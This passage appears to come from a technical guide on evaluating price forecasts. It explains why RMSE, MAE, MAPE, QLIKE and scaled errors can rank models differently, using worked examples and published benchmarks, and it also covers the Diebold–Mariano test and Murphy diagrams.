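| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The four measures are as follows, with the no-change forecast for comparison:

| | G | H | No-change | Better of G and H |
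|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE on increments | 1.46 | 2.18 | 2.92 | G |
| MAE on increments | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.50 | G |
| MAE on prices | 1.63 | 1.25 | 3.75 | H |
| MAPE on prices (percent) | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | G |

G leads on price changes, but the ranking reverses on prices and again on percentage errors. From 100 dollars, H's forecast increments are 3 dollars too low and then 3 dollars too high, so its price is right by the second step. G's are 2 dollars too low both times, which leaves its price 4 dollars too low. That puts H ahead on MAE on prices. Dividing by the price turns G's 4-dollar error into 3.7 percent and H's one-dollar errors at prices of 11 and 12 dollars into 9.1 and 8.3 percent, which puts G ahead again.

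A table with only RMSE on increments and MAPE on prices would show G winning on both, but someone who needs the price in dollars would be better off with H. Agreement between the first and last measures therefore doesn't rule out reversals at the steps between them.

### Checking the diagnosis

If errors adding up from step to step reversed the ranking, the reversal should disappear in one-step-ahead forecasts. It does here. One step ahead, the MAE on prices is 1.25 for G and 2.00 for H. Two steps ahead, it is 2.00 for G and 0.50 for H.

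The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose model J's forecast price changes are 1 dollar too low on each of two days, while model K's is right on the first day and 2.50 dollars too low on the second.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on increments | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| MAE on increments | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| RMSE on prices | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| MAE on prices | 1.50 | 1.25 |

K ranks ahead only on MAE on prices, so reversing the ranking takes both accumulation and the switch from squared to absolute errors. An analyst who goes from RMSE on increments to MAE on increments, and then to MAE on prices, will conclude that accumulation alone reversed it. One who goes through RMSE on prices instead will conclude that the switch to absolute errors did. RMSE on prices is therefore worth calculating as a fifth measure. It is 2.25 for G and 1.66 for H, so both routes give the same diagnosis for that pair.

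When MAE and MAPE on prices rank two models differently, the cause may be that MAPE gives more weight to dates with low prices, that it rewards low forecasts, or both. Dividing each error by the last known price instead of the actual one separates these effects. Errors at low prices still get more weight, but the divisor no longer depends on the outcome, so the reward for forecasting low disappears. G's average is then 2.75 percent and H's is 5.75 percent, so the unequal weights are enough to explain why G wins. The same test on the four-quarter share example gives 7.75 percent for model A and 7.0 percent for model B, so B still wins, but by about half its margin on MAPE.

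### Changing the back-transformation

The next step is to repeat the comparison with the prices rebuilt in a different way. For forecasts of increments, the main check is whether both models' forecasts start from the same kind of price. If G's software adds the second increment to its own first price forecast, as it should here, but H's adds it to the actual price, H's price errors become 1, 0, 3 and −3. H's MAE on prices then rises from 1.25 to 1.75, so G now has the lower MAE, at 1.63, although neither model's forecast increments have changed.

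For models of log returns, the analyst can calculate each model's prices twice, once with the plain exponential and once with the correction for the mean. If the models change places when both use the same version, the original table compared medians with means. If the order is the same in both versions, the choice between median and mean did not cause the reversal.

### When a few forecasts decide the ranking

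Leaving out one origin at a time shows how much a ranking depends on each origin. With only the forecasts from 10 dollars, G has the lower MAE on prices (0.25 against 1.00) and the lower MAPE (2.3 against 8.7 percent). With only those from 100 dollars, H has the lower MAE (1.50 against 3.00) and the lower MAPE (1.4 against 2.8 percent). The two measures rank the models differently in the full sample only because the forecasts from 100 dollars determine the MAE ranking and those from 10 dollars determine the MAPE ranking.

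The dispute between Zellner and Chatfield over the M-competition, where five of 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, was about the same problem on a larger scale. If, for example, the errors on five series are 100 times as large as those on the other 996, the five supply 98 percent of the total squared error and 33 percent of the total absolute error. The winning method had the lowest RMSE on the pooled errors, but that was little evidence of how it would do on a typical series.

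A single share can have the same problem if its price has risen a lot or if the sample includes a crash. If removing a few dates restores the original order, the reader should know which dates they are.

### Noise and the no-change forecast: the S&P 500

Even when a diagnosis is correct, the difference it explains may be only noise, or both models may be worse than no model at all. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) give an example of both problems in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They forecast the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, one day ahead. Their training data began in January 2006, and the test covered 966 trading days from about September 2021 to July 2025.

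Sitaula and Opitz compared five kinds of linear regression with 24 neural network designs. Some of the networks were plain recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one step at a time, and the others were LSTMs, a type of RNN that can retain information for longer. The researchers trained each network design 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The models used the latest closing price, five market and economic indicators, such as the unemployment rate, and three technical indicators calculated from past prices.

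| Model | RMSE (index points) | MAPE (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 53.16 | 0.817 |
| Best RNN (three layers) | 53.97 | 0.837 |
| Best LSTM (one layer) | 54.06 | 0.843 |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | 0.864 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 54.78 | 0.848 |
| Ordinary least squares | 54.83 | 0.848 |
| Ridge regression | 55.08 | 0.859 |
| Elastic net regression | 55.19 | 0.876 |

Among the regressions, lasso has the lowest RMSE but only the fourth-lowest MAPE. The horizon is one day, so errors cannot have accumulated across days, and RMSE would be the same on daily changes as on closing levels. The cause must be the switch from squared to absolute errors, the division by the index level, or both. The missing MAE would help identify the cause. If lasso's MAE is higher than that of ordinary least squares, the switch to absolute errors reversed their order, and if it is lower, the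 division did.

Lasso's RMSE is 0.20 index points, or 0.4 percent, lower than that of ordinary least squares. Sitaula and Opitz did not test this difference, but they compared the no-change forecast with averages of ten networks using the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of equal forecast accuracy. The LSTM average had an RMSE of 53.90 and the RNN average 53.71. If each average were as accurate as the no-change forecast, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be 0.18 for the LSTM average and 0.25 for the RNN average.

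Those results also give a rough idea of the noise. The LSTM average's mean squared error was 79.5 higher than that of the no-change forecast, with a standard error of about 59. The mean squared errors of lasso and ordinary least squares differ by only 22. Two regressions on the same inputs probably make more similar errors than a network and the no-change forecast, so the standard error of their difference may be smaller than 59. The published results are not enough to tell whether the lead is real.

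The no-change forecast beats both regressions on both measures. It also has a lower RMSE than the average for each network design. Explaining why lasso's rank changes would therefore not help anyone choose a forecast for the next day's close.

Chance also affects the networks' training. Sitaula and Opitz trained single-layer RNNs 180 times. The best run had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly better than the no-change forecast, but the average for each design was between 56.16 and 58.79. Reporting only the best run would have made the RNNs appear to beat the no-change forecast. Some of the gaps in the table are also smaller than an inconsistency in the study. Its results table gives the three-layer RNN a mean RMSE of 53.97, but its text gives 54.62. The higher figure would put that RNN behind the best LSTM.

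Some published studies also smooth the actual prices before measuring errors. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving forecasts of the actual prices. That reduction is far larger than most differences between their models, so an analyst should first check that every measure uses unsmoothed prices.

### Why R² on prices is close to 1

Sitaula and Opitz also report the correlation between forecast and actual index levels. The no-change forecast has the highest correlation, and every model's correlation lies between 0.9967 and 0.9973, which looks like nearly perfect forecasting.

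For the no-change forecast, the error on each day is the day's price change, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (P_t-P_{t-1})^2}{\sum_t (P_t-\bar P)^2}$$

where $\bar P$ is the average price in the test period. The numerator contains one-day moves, while the denominator depends on how far the price wandered over the whole period. Over $n$ days, the variance of a random walk around its own average is, on average, about $n/6$ times the variance of a daily change. This gives an $R^2$ of roughly $1-6/n$ for a forecast with no predictive skill, although individual price paths vary a lot. For 966 days, the formula gives 0.994, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.997, about what Sitaula and Opitz found.

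A longer test period therefore raises $R^2$ even if the forecasts are no better. It also makes large differences in accuracy look small. The no-change forecast's RMSE and correlation imply that the index had a standard deviation of about 720 points over the test period, so a model with twice the no-change forecast's RMSE would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

Correlation also fails to detect a constant bias, because adding the same number to every forecast does not change it. Subtracting 500 points from every no-change forecast would leave the correlation with actual levels at 0.9973 but lower $R^2$, as defined above, to about 0.52.

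Calculating $R^2$ on daily changes removes most of the illusion of accuracy. This $R^2$ is zero for a model that does only as well as forecasting the average change every day. Calculated from the published RMSEs, lasso's is about −0.06.

### How often the measures disagree

RMSE and MAE usually rank models similarly on financial prices. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, compared nine neural network designs on hourly prices for four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four share indices. The study used 918 training runs, including 270 for tuning. The networks forecast every hour up to 4 or 24 hours ahead, and Saidd converted the forecasts back to prices before measuring errors.

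Nine designs form 36 pairs, so the three asset classes give 108 comparisons. Average RMSE and average MAE rank the two designs differently in only one, between the networks N-HiTS and TimesNet on cryptocurrencies. N-HiTS has a slightly lower RMSE (352.91 against 352.92) but a higher MAE (255.77 against 249.41). These results cover only the switch from squared to absolute errors on prices, because Saidd did not report MAPE, nor RMSE or MAE on price changes.

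The averages also give some assets much more weight than others. Bitcoin accounts for 93 percent of the average cryptocurrency RMSE for ModernTCN, the highest-ranked network, because its price in dollars is high. The euro–dollar rate accounts for about half a percent of ModernTCN's average for exchange rates. N-HiTS had the lowest RMSE in three of the eight combinations of cryptocurrency and horizon, but it ranks sixth of nine on the average because it did poorly on bitcoin. Saidd's main ranking avoids this problem by ranking the networks separately for each asset and horizon and then averaging the ranks. ModernTCN came first in 18 of the 24 combinations.

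Saidd did not include the no-change forecast, but the way the errors grow with the horizon gives a clue to how it would have done. For a random walk whose steps have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the no-change forecast over the first $h$ steps is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+2+\dots+h)}{h} = \sigma^2\,\frac{h+1}{2}$$

That is $2.5\sigma^2$ for 4 hours and $12.5\sigma^2$ for 24, so RMSE grows by a factor of $\sqrt5$, an increase of 124 percent. For the three assets with published figures, ModernTCN's RMSE increased by 121 or 122 percent. The networks forecast the direction of price changes correctly only 50.08 percent of the time. Both results would be expected if the best networks did little more than repeat the last price. They do not prove this, but the ranking may mainly reflect how closely each network approximates the no-change forecast.

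Error measures rank models differently more often when a few errors are enormous. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 series of computer traffic from the payments company Alipay. The rank correlation between MAE and mean squared error (MSE) was 0.733 overall and averaged 0.847 within individual test settings. With ten models, a correlation of 0.733 means a model typically moves about two places when the measure changes.

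Xue and colleagues describe the measures as highly consistent, and CrossFormer, a transformer network, came first overall on both. The picture is less reassuring within the eight groups into which they divided the series, by strength of trend, strength of seasonality and how regular the series were:

| Trend | Seasonality | Regularity | Lowest average MAE | Lowest average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
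| High | High | High | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 |
| High | High | Low | TiRex | PatchTST |
| High | Low | High | CrossFormer | PatchTST |
| High | Low | Low | CrossFormer | TimesFM-2.5 |
| Low | High | High | Chronos-2 | CrossFormer |
| Low | High | Low | Chronos-2 | CrossFormer |
| Low | Low | High | CrossFormer | PatchTST |
| Low | Low | Low | CrossFormer | CrossFormer |

The same model wins on both measures in only two of the eight groups. For series with a strong trend, weak seasonality and low regularity, CrossFormer has an average MAE of 0.60 and an average MSE of 587, a combination that only rare, huge errors can produce. If one adds up CrossFormer's average MSEs for the eight groups, this group supplies 97 percent of the total. TimesFM-2.5 would have a lower total than CrossFormer, even though CrossFormer has the lower average MSE in the other seven groups.

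Xue and colleagues also ranked the models in each individual test and averaged the ranks. CrossFormer has the best average rank in all eight groups on MSE and in five on MAE, so the two measures agree on the best model in five groups instead of two. A huge error can do no more than put a model last in that test, so ranking limits the influence of the few series where squared and absolute errors differ most.

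In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), Koutsandreas and co-authors reviewed the most common measures and compared them in a large empirical study. They found "only small discrepancies" between measures, especially between those of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. This may be partly because they judged forecasting methods by their average rank. Their result is good evidence that the choice of measure rarely changes which method does best across a large collection of series, but weaker evidence about two models of one share price, where there are no other series to average over.

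The S&P 500 results fit this pattern too. Sitaula and Opitz tested six designs in each of the four network families, which makes 60 within-family pairs. RMSE and MAPE rank two of these pairs differently, and the RMSE gaps in those pairs are only 0.02 and 0.11 points. Among the five regressions, the two measures rank three of the ten pairs differently, and all three include lasso. Most of these reversals are between models with nearly the same accuracy, but that alone does not explain why lasso falls three places.

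### A reversal that came from pooling

Analysts can also blame a measure for a reversal it did not cause. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a Google model with 330 million parameters that forecasts new series without further training. They simulated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine known processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 or 200 past observations), and forecast the next 12 values of each series.

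One process generated monthly data with a seasonal pattern that changes over time. MAPE ranked the seasonal no-change forecast first and TimesFM-3 second. MASE, which divides a model's average error by the average error of past seasonal no-change forecasts, ranked an automatic ARIMA method first for series with 48 or more observations. Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute the change in ranking to MAPE's asymmetry between forecasts that are too high and too low.

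However, they report MASE separately for each length and only one MAPE for the whole process, which appears to be an average over all four lengths. Averaging MASE over the lengths as well gives a like-for-like comparison:

| Method | MASE, 24 observations | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | Average MASE | MAPE (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal no-change | 1.029 | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 | 1.027 | 2.360 |
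| TimesFM-3 | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 | 1.225 | 2.801 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.284 | 1.014 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.268 | 2.862 |
| Average of three classical methods | 3.084 | 1.395 | 1.839 | 1.700 | 2.005 | 4.538 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.602 | 1.720 | 2.407 | 1.085 | 2.204 | 4.986 |
| Theta | 4.146 | 1.944 | 2.910 | 4.155 | 3.289 | 7.471 |

Average MASE ranks all six methods in the same order as MAPE does. The reversal came from including the shortest series, on which ARIMA did badly. With only two years of data, the automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model for this process, while the seasonal no-change forecast repeated the previous year's values.

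The figures suggest that asymmetry had little effect. MAPE is between 2.26 and 2.30 times the average MASE for every method, a variation of less than 2 percent. On the series with 96 observations, ARIMA's MASE is 12 percent lower than that of the seasonal no-change forecast, so changing the measure would need to have a much larger effect than this to reverse their order. These series also start from a level of about 100, and the better methods have errors of 2 or 3 percent. With so little uncertainty, forecasting low would not reduce MAPE by much. Separate MAPE figures for each series length would settle the question.

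The same calculation for the other processes shows a few reversals that pooling does not explain. MAPE is available for eight of the nine processes, which gives 120 pairs of methods. MAPE and average MASE rank four of those pairs differently. Three of the four come from the process that most resembles a price, an ARIMA process with drift whose level wanders. There, the average of the three classical methods has the lowest MASE and TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE. The three methods involved are within about 2 percent of one another on both measures, so the difference could easily be noise.

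### Changing only the reported number

In the ninth process, about 70 percent of the values are zero, as in sales of a slow-moving product, so MAPE is undefined. TimesFM-3 beat automatic ARIMA on MASE for this process but lost on RMSSE, the corresponding measure based on squared errors. Ebrahim and El-Kotory then scored a different number from the same predictive distribution. TimesFM-3 normally reports the median, and they replaced it with the average of the nine quantiles that the model produces, which approximates the mean. The ranges cover the four series lengths:

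| | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |

TimesFM-3's advantage on MASE and its disadvantage on RMSSE both largely disappear, although the model and its predicted probabilities are the same. The two measures had ranked the models differently because TimesFM-3 reported a median and ARIMA a mean. Forecasting zero for every period gave an even lower MASE, between 0.668 and 0.718, so TimesFM-3's advantage on MASE was not a sign of special skill.

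## Choosing the loss and running the comparison

Which ranking to use depends on how much a forecast error harms the person who relies on the forecast, so finding the cause of a reversal is not enough to choose one.

### What an error costs

Suppose a company has promised to buy 100 shares for its staff at the end of each quarter and budgets for them using the forecast price. Each dollar of error in the forecast makes the budget wrong by 100 dollars, whatever the share costs. In the four-quarter example, the budget errors total 1,500 dollars with model A and 1,600 dollars with model B, so the company should use A.

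An investor who puts 1,000 dollars into the share at the start of each quarter gets 20 shares when the price is 50 dollars and 12.5 when it is 80. Model A's forecasts of what the holding will be worth are off by a total of 310 dollars and model B's by 280, so this investor should use B.

A plan that covers several dates depends on the price on each date. If the company buys 100 shares on each of four days from a single budget, the budget error is 100 times the sum of the four price errors. With models C and D from the multi-step example, the price errors sum to 10 and 4 dollars, so the budget falls short by 1,000 dollars with C and 400 with D. GFESM also scores the whole path, but this budget depends only on the total of the four prices, so the company should forecast and score that total.

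Some features of a price path can't be worked out from separate forecasts for each date. If the prices on two days are independent and each is equally likely to be 90 or 110 dollars, the mean price is 100 dollars on each day, but the mean of the higher of the two prices is 105 dollars. A forecaster who needs the highest price has to simulate whole paths.

A shortfall can also cost more than a surplus. If each dollar missing from the budget costs the company three times as much as each idle dollar, the company should set aside the 75 percent quantile of the price distribution. This amount has a 75 percent chance of being enough, and the 75 percent comes from 3/(3+1) = 0.75.

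Once the cost is clear, the forecaster can name the target and choose a loss that is consistent for it:

| What the user needs | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost proportional to the error in dollars | Median price | Absolute error |
| Forecasts that are right on average in dollars and can be added up | Mean price | Squared error |
| Cost proportional to the relative error | Median price | Absolute log ratio |
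| Forecasts that are right on average, with errors judged relative to the price | Mean price | QLIKE |
| Shortfalls cost three times as much as excesses | 75 percent quantile | Absolute error, with forecasts that are too low weighted three times as heavily |

For the investor with 1,000 dollars, the absolute error divided by the purchase price matches the cost exactly. The absolute log ratio and QLIKE are general replacements for MAPE when there is no such purchase price.

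### The absolute log ratio

Tofallis recommends replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the accuracy ratio, $\ln(x/y)$, where $x$ is the forecast price and $y$ the actual price. Its absolute value is the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given factor. If the price is 100 dollars, forecasts of 50 and 200 both score 0.693, while their percentage errors are 50 and 100 percent.

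The absolute log ratio is the absolute error on the log price, so its target is the median price. Squaring the log ratio changes the target to the geometric mean, which is the exponential of the mean log price. Tofallis proved this for least-squares regression. If the price is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 dollars, the median is 100 and the geometric mean is 90.86.

For forecasts one step ahead, the error on the log price equals the error on the log return, so the mean absolute log ratio on prices equals the MAE on log returns, and the two always rank models the same way. The comparison can include a model of dollar increments, because its forecast price implies a forecast log return. For forecasts several steps ahead, the log ratio equals the error on the log return over the whole horizon, so a table should report errors on that return instead of on single-period returns.

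In simulations where random errors multiplied the true value instead of adding to it, Tofallis found that the log ratio was much better than MAPE for selecting models.

### QLIKE

For a user who needs the mean price but cares about relative errors, a suitable loss is QLIKE:

$$L(x,y) = \frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

The loss is zero when the forecast is exact and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of price to forecast, so switching from dollars to cents leaves it unchanged. To find the best forecast, write $\mu$ for the mean of the price $Y$ and take the expected loss:

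$$E[L(x,Y)] = \frac{\mu}{x} + \ln x - E[\ln Y] - 1$$

Its derivative with respect to the forecast is

$$-\frac{\mu}{x^2}+\frac{1}{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{x^2}$$

This is negative when the forecast is below the mean and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at $x=\mu$.

QLIKE comes from research on volatility, where the true value is never observable. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derived the conditions under which a loss still ranks forecasts correctly when the analyst has only a noisy estimate of the true volatility, and QLIKE meets them. Apart from rescaled versions of itself, QLIKE is also the only loss that is consistent for the mean and depends solely on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

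QLIKE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, even though forecasting the mean minimizes the expected loss. For a price of 100 dollars, a forecast of 50 scores 0.307 and a forecast of 150 scores 0.072. For small errors, QLIKE is about half the squared relative error, so the square root of twice the average QLIKE is roughly the root-mean-square percentage error. It is 7.6 percent for model A and 6.4 percent for model B.

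Both replacements fix the three-price example, in which MAPE favored a forecast of 50 dollars:

| Forecast | Expected MAPE (percent) | Expected absolute log ratio × 100 | Expected QLIKE × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **38.9** | 59.7 | 40.3 |
| 100 | 44.4 | **36.6** | **9.6** |
| 150 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 16.8 |

Both losses need positive forecasts. A model that adds up dollar increments can forecast a negative price at long horizons, so the analyst should decide before the test how to treat such a forecast.

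### MASE and RMSSE

Scaled errors solve a different problem, which is how to average over series with very different prices. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. With $n$ forecasts, $T$ training prices and the plain no-change forecast as the benchmark, MASE and its squared-error counterpart, RMSSE, are

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|P_t-P_{t-1}|}, \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(P_t-P_{t-1})^2}}$$

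The forecaster knows the divisor at the forecast origin, so MASE is consistent for the median, like MAE, and RMSSE is consistent for the mean, like RMSE. On a single series with one common divisor, MASE ranks models exactly as MAE does, and RMSSE ranks them exactly as RMSE does.

Across series the order can change. Suppose models M and N each forecast two shares:

| | Typical past move | M's MAE | N's MAE | M's MASE | N's MASE |
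|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile share | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Quiet share | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | | 2.30 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

M has the lower average MAE because its errors on the volatile share are smaller than N's, while N has the lower average MASE because its errors on the quiet share are half as large as M's.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object to taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios. If a model's error is half the benchmark's on one series and twice the benchmark's on another, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which favors the benchmark. They recommend the geometric mean, which is 1 here and which ranks methods the same way whichever one serves as the benchmark. But the arithmetic mean is right when the loss on each series is proportional to the ratio, because the total loss is then 2 for the benchmark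 and 2.5 for the model.

A model with a MASE above 1 can still be more accurate than the no-change forecast. If a share moved by 20 cents a day in the training period and by 2 dollars a day in the test period, the no-change forecast itself has a MASE of 10. The horizon matters too, because the divisor uses one-step errors. For a random walk with steady volatility, the no-change forecast's MASE is about 4.5 for forecasts twenty days ahead.

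The divisor must also be the same for every model. Suppose one model trains on ten years of prices, with a typical daily move of 0.80 dollars, and has an MAE of 1.50. Another trains on only the latest year, with a typical move of 2 dollars, and has an MAE of 1.60. If each MAE is divided by the typical move in that model's own training data, the MASEs are 1.88 and 0.80, so the less accurate model appears more than twice as good. The *rMAE* page in the documentation for epftoolbox, a software package for electricity price forecasting, describes this problem. The problem also occurs with rolling training windows, and an average of models trained on different windows has no obvious divisor.

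The remedy there is relative MAE, which divides a model's MAE by the no-change forecast's MAE over the test period. The result depends heavily on which no-change forecast the analyst uses. In epftoolbox's example, the same neural-network forecasts have a relative MAE of 0.40 against last week's prices and 0.53 against a benchmark that uses the previous day's prices for part of the week.

### Running the comparison

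All models should forecast the same dates from the same origins, using only what was known at each origin. The March unemployment figure, for example, is not yet available at the end of March. If a model has no forecast for some date, the analyst should compare it with the others only on the dates they share.

In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) followed the timetable of a real market. Every day in 2024, they had 26 model versions forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices in five European markets. They retrained the statistical and machine-learning models daily on the latest data and also included several large pre-trained models, which forecast new series without further training.

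Ensuring that all models have the same information is harder with pre-trained ones. The downloadable models came out between March and December 2024, so some of their training data could have included prices from the test year. A test period that begins after the last release would rule this out.

Each model's forecast should also be the statistic that suits the loss, such as the median or the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that compare models by MAE but train only the proposed model on absolute errors, which puts rivals trained on squared errors at a disadvantage. If a model forecasts the median log return, exponentiating that forecast without a correction suits the absolute log ratio. QLIKE and squared error require the mean price, so the forecast needs a correction. The analyst should first try this correction on data that precede the test period.

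Every comparison table should include the no-change forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Barbara Rossi's survey of exchange-rate forecasting, which found that a random walk without drift, which is the same forecast, was the hardest benchmark to beat. Series with a strong daily or weekly pattern also need a seasonal version, and which version looks better can depend on the error measure. In the electricity study, yesterday's price at the same hour was the best simple benchmark on MAE and RMSE, but the last known price was best on sMAPE.

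### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the standard test of whether a difference in average loss could be due to chance. For each origin $i$, let $d_i$ be the first model's loss minus the second's, and let $\bar d$ be the average over $n$ origins. The statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

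where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the $d_i$ and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between values $k$ origins apart. If the models are equally accurate and there are many origins, DM is approximately standard normal, so values beyond about ±2 are unlikely.

The covariances correct for overlapping horizons. Five-day forecasts from Monday and Tuesday share four days of price changes, so their losses tend to move together and provide less evidence than losses from two forecasts that don't overlap. If the correlation between loss differences falls linearly from 1 at the same origin to 0 five origins apart, $\hat V$ is five times $\hat\gamma_0$. Ignoring the overlap would then turn a statistic of 1.1 into one of 2.5.

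The estimate $\hat V$ can come out negative in small samples. Analysts often avoid this by giving the more distant covariances less weight, as in the Newey–West estimator. A common small-sample adjustment multiplies DM by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

For models A and B, the DM statistic is −0.67 with squared errors, which favors A, and 0.47 with absolute log ratios, which favors B. With the adjustment, equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large 60 percent of the time for squared errors and 71 percent of the time for absolute log ratios. The reversal in the four-quarter example therefore doesn't show that either model is better by either measure.

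The test compares models only on the loss used in it. Hornek and colleagues added up the absolute errors over each day's 24 hours and tested the daily totals, so each forecast origin had one loss for the whole path. No pre-trained model was significantly better than MSTL, a statistical model that handles several seasonal patterns. Because the test used absolute errors, it doesn't show whether any of them was significantly better on sMAPE, on which a pre-trained model called TimeMoE came first in some countries.

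Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Comparing 26 models in both directions takes 650 one-sided tests. At a threshold of 0.1, about 65 of them would come out significant even if all the models were equally accurate.

Comparisons with the no-change forecast need extra care because many models contain it as a special case. A regression of each increment on the previous one becomes the no-change forecast when its intercept and slope are both zero. If those are the true values, the two sets of forecasts become nearly identical as the training sample grows, and the normal approximation can fail. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht propose a framework for testing models that may overlap in this way. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) developed tests that keep estimation error in the comparison, which suits models re-estimated on a training window of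 fixed length.

### Two losses with the same target can still disagree

Naming the target rules out MAPE, but it leaves many consistent losses. Suppose A and B consider errors in either direction equally likely, so that each forecast is both a mean and a median:

| Target | Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | MAE (dollars) | **3.75** | 4.00 |
| Median | Absolute log ratio × 100 | 6.79 | **5.30** |
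| Mean | RMSE (dollars) | **3.91** | 5.05 |
| Mean | QLIKE × 1,000 | 2.92 | **2.05** |

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019; journal version 2020) shows when such disagreements can persist no matter how many forecasts the analyst collects. All losses consistent for a target give the same ranking if both models are correct, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss, and in practice at least one nearly always fails.

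Patton simulated 10,000 observations of a persistent series, similar to inflation or long-term bond yields, in which each value depends on the previous five. The simulation compared the no-change forecast with forecasts from the correct type of model, estimated from the latest 100 observations. The no-change forecast had the lower squared error because estimation error made the model's forecasts worse. Under some other losses that are also consistent for the mean, the estimated model did better.

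Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a way to check all these losses at once. Imagine an investor who can buy a share at a fixed price $\theta$ when the quarter ends, but must decide beforehand. The investor agrees to buy if the forecast is above $\theta$. A wrong decision costs the difference between $\theta$ and the actual price, so the loss is

$$S_\theta(x,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

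Every loss consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of these simple losses over all values of $\theta$. Equal weights give squared error. Weights of $1/\theta^2$ give QLIKE, as this integral shows for a forecast below the price:

$$\int_x^y \frac{y-\theta}{\theta^2}\,d\theta = \frac{y}{x}-1-\ln\frac{y}{x}$$

A *Murphy diagram* plots each model's average simple loss against $\theta$. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model is at least as good on every loss consistent for the mean. With real data, the analyst only needs to check $\theta$ at each forecast value and just below it. Here are five points from the diagram for A and B:

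| $\theta$ (dollars) | A's average loss | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 95 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 0 |

The curves cross, so neither model is better for every investor. QLIKE weights a threshold of 43 dollars almost five times as heavily as one of 95 dollars, so it ranks B higher.

A similar diagram can be drawn for the median, with a fixed penalty for each wrong decision. Equal weights give absolute error, and weights of $1/\theta$ give the absolute log ratio.

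Curves may also cross by chance. Patton compared forecasts of US inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those from the Michigan survey of consumers, as did Ehm and colleagues. The professionals did slightly better on squared error, but the consumers did better on losses that gave high inflation more weight. The consumers better forecast the high inflation up to 1992, which Ehm and colleagues suggest may explain this result. But with 129 quarters of data, Ehm and colleagues' 95 percent confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, and Patton found no significant difference under any loss either.

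Other rankings are more stable. Ehm and colleagues also compared the professionals' probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter with those from a simple statistical model. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower average loss at every threshold, but the difference was statistically significant only at low thresholds.

### Scoring whole distributions

If a model produces a predictive distribution, the analyst can score the whole distribution instead of choosing between its mean and median. A *scoring rule* assigns the distribution a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five simulated forecasters whose relative skill is set by the simulation's design. Two proper rules ranked them correctly,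 while an improper rule ranked a pessimistic forecaster first.

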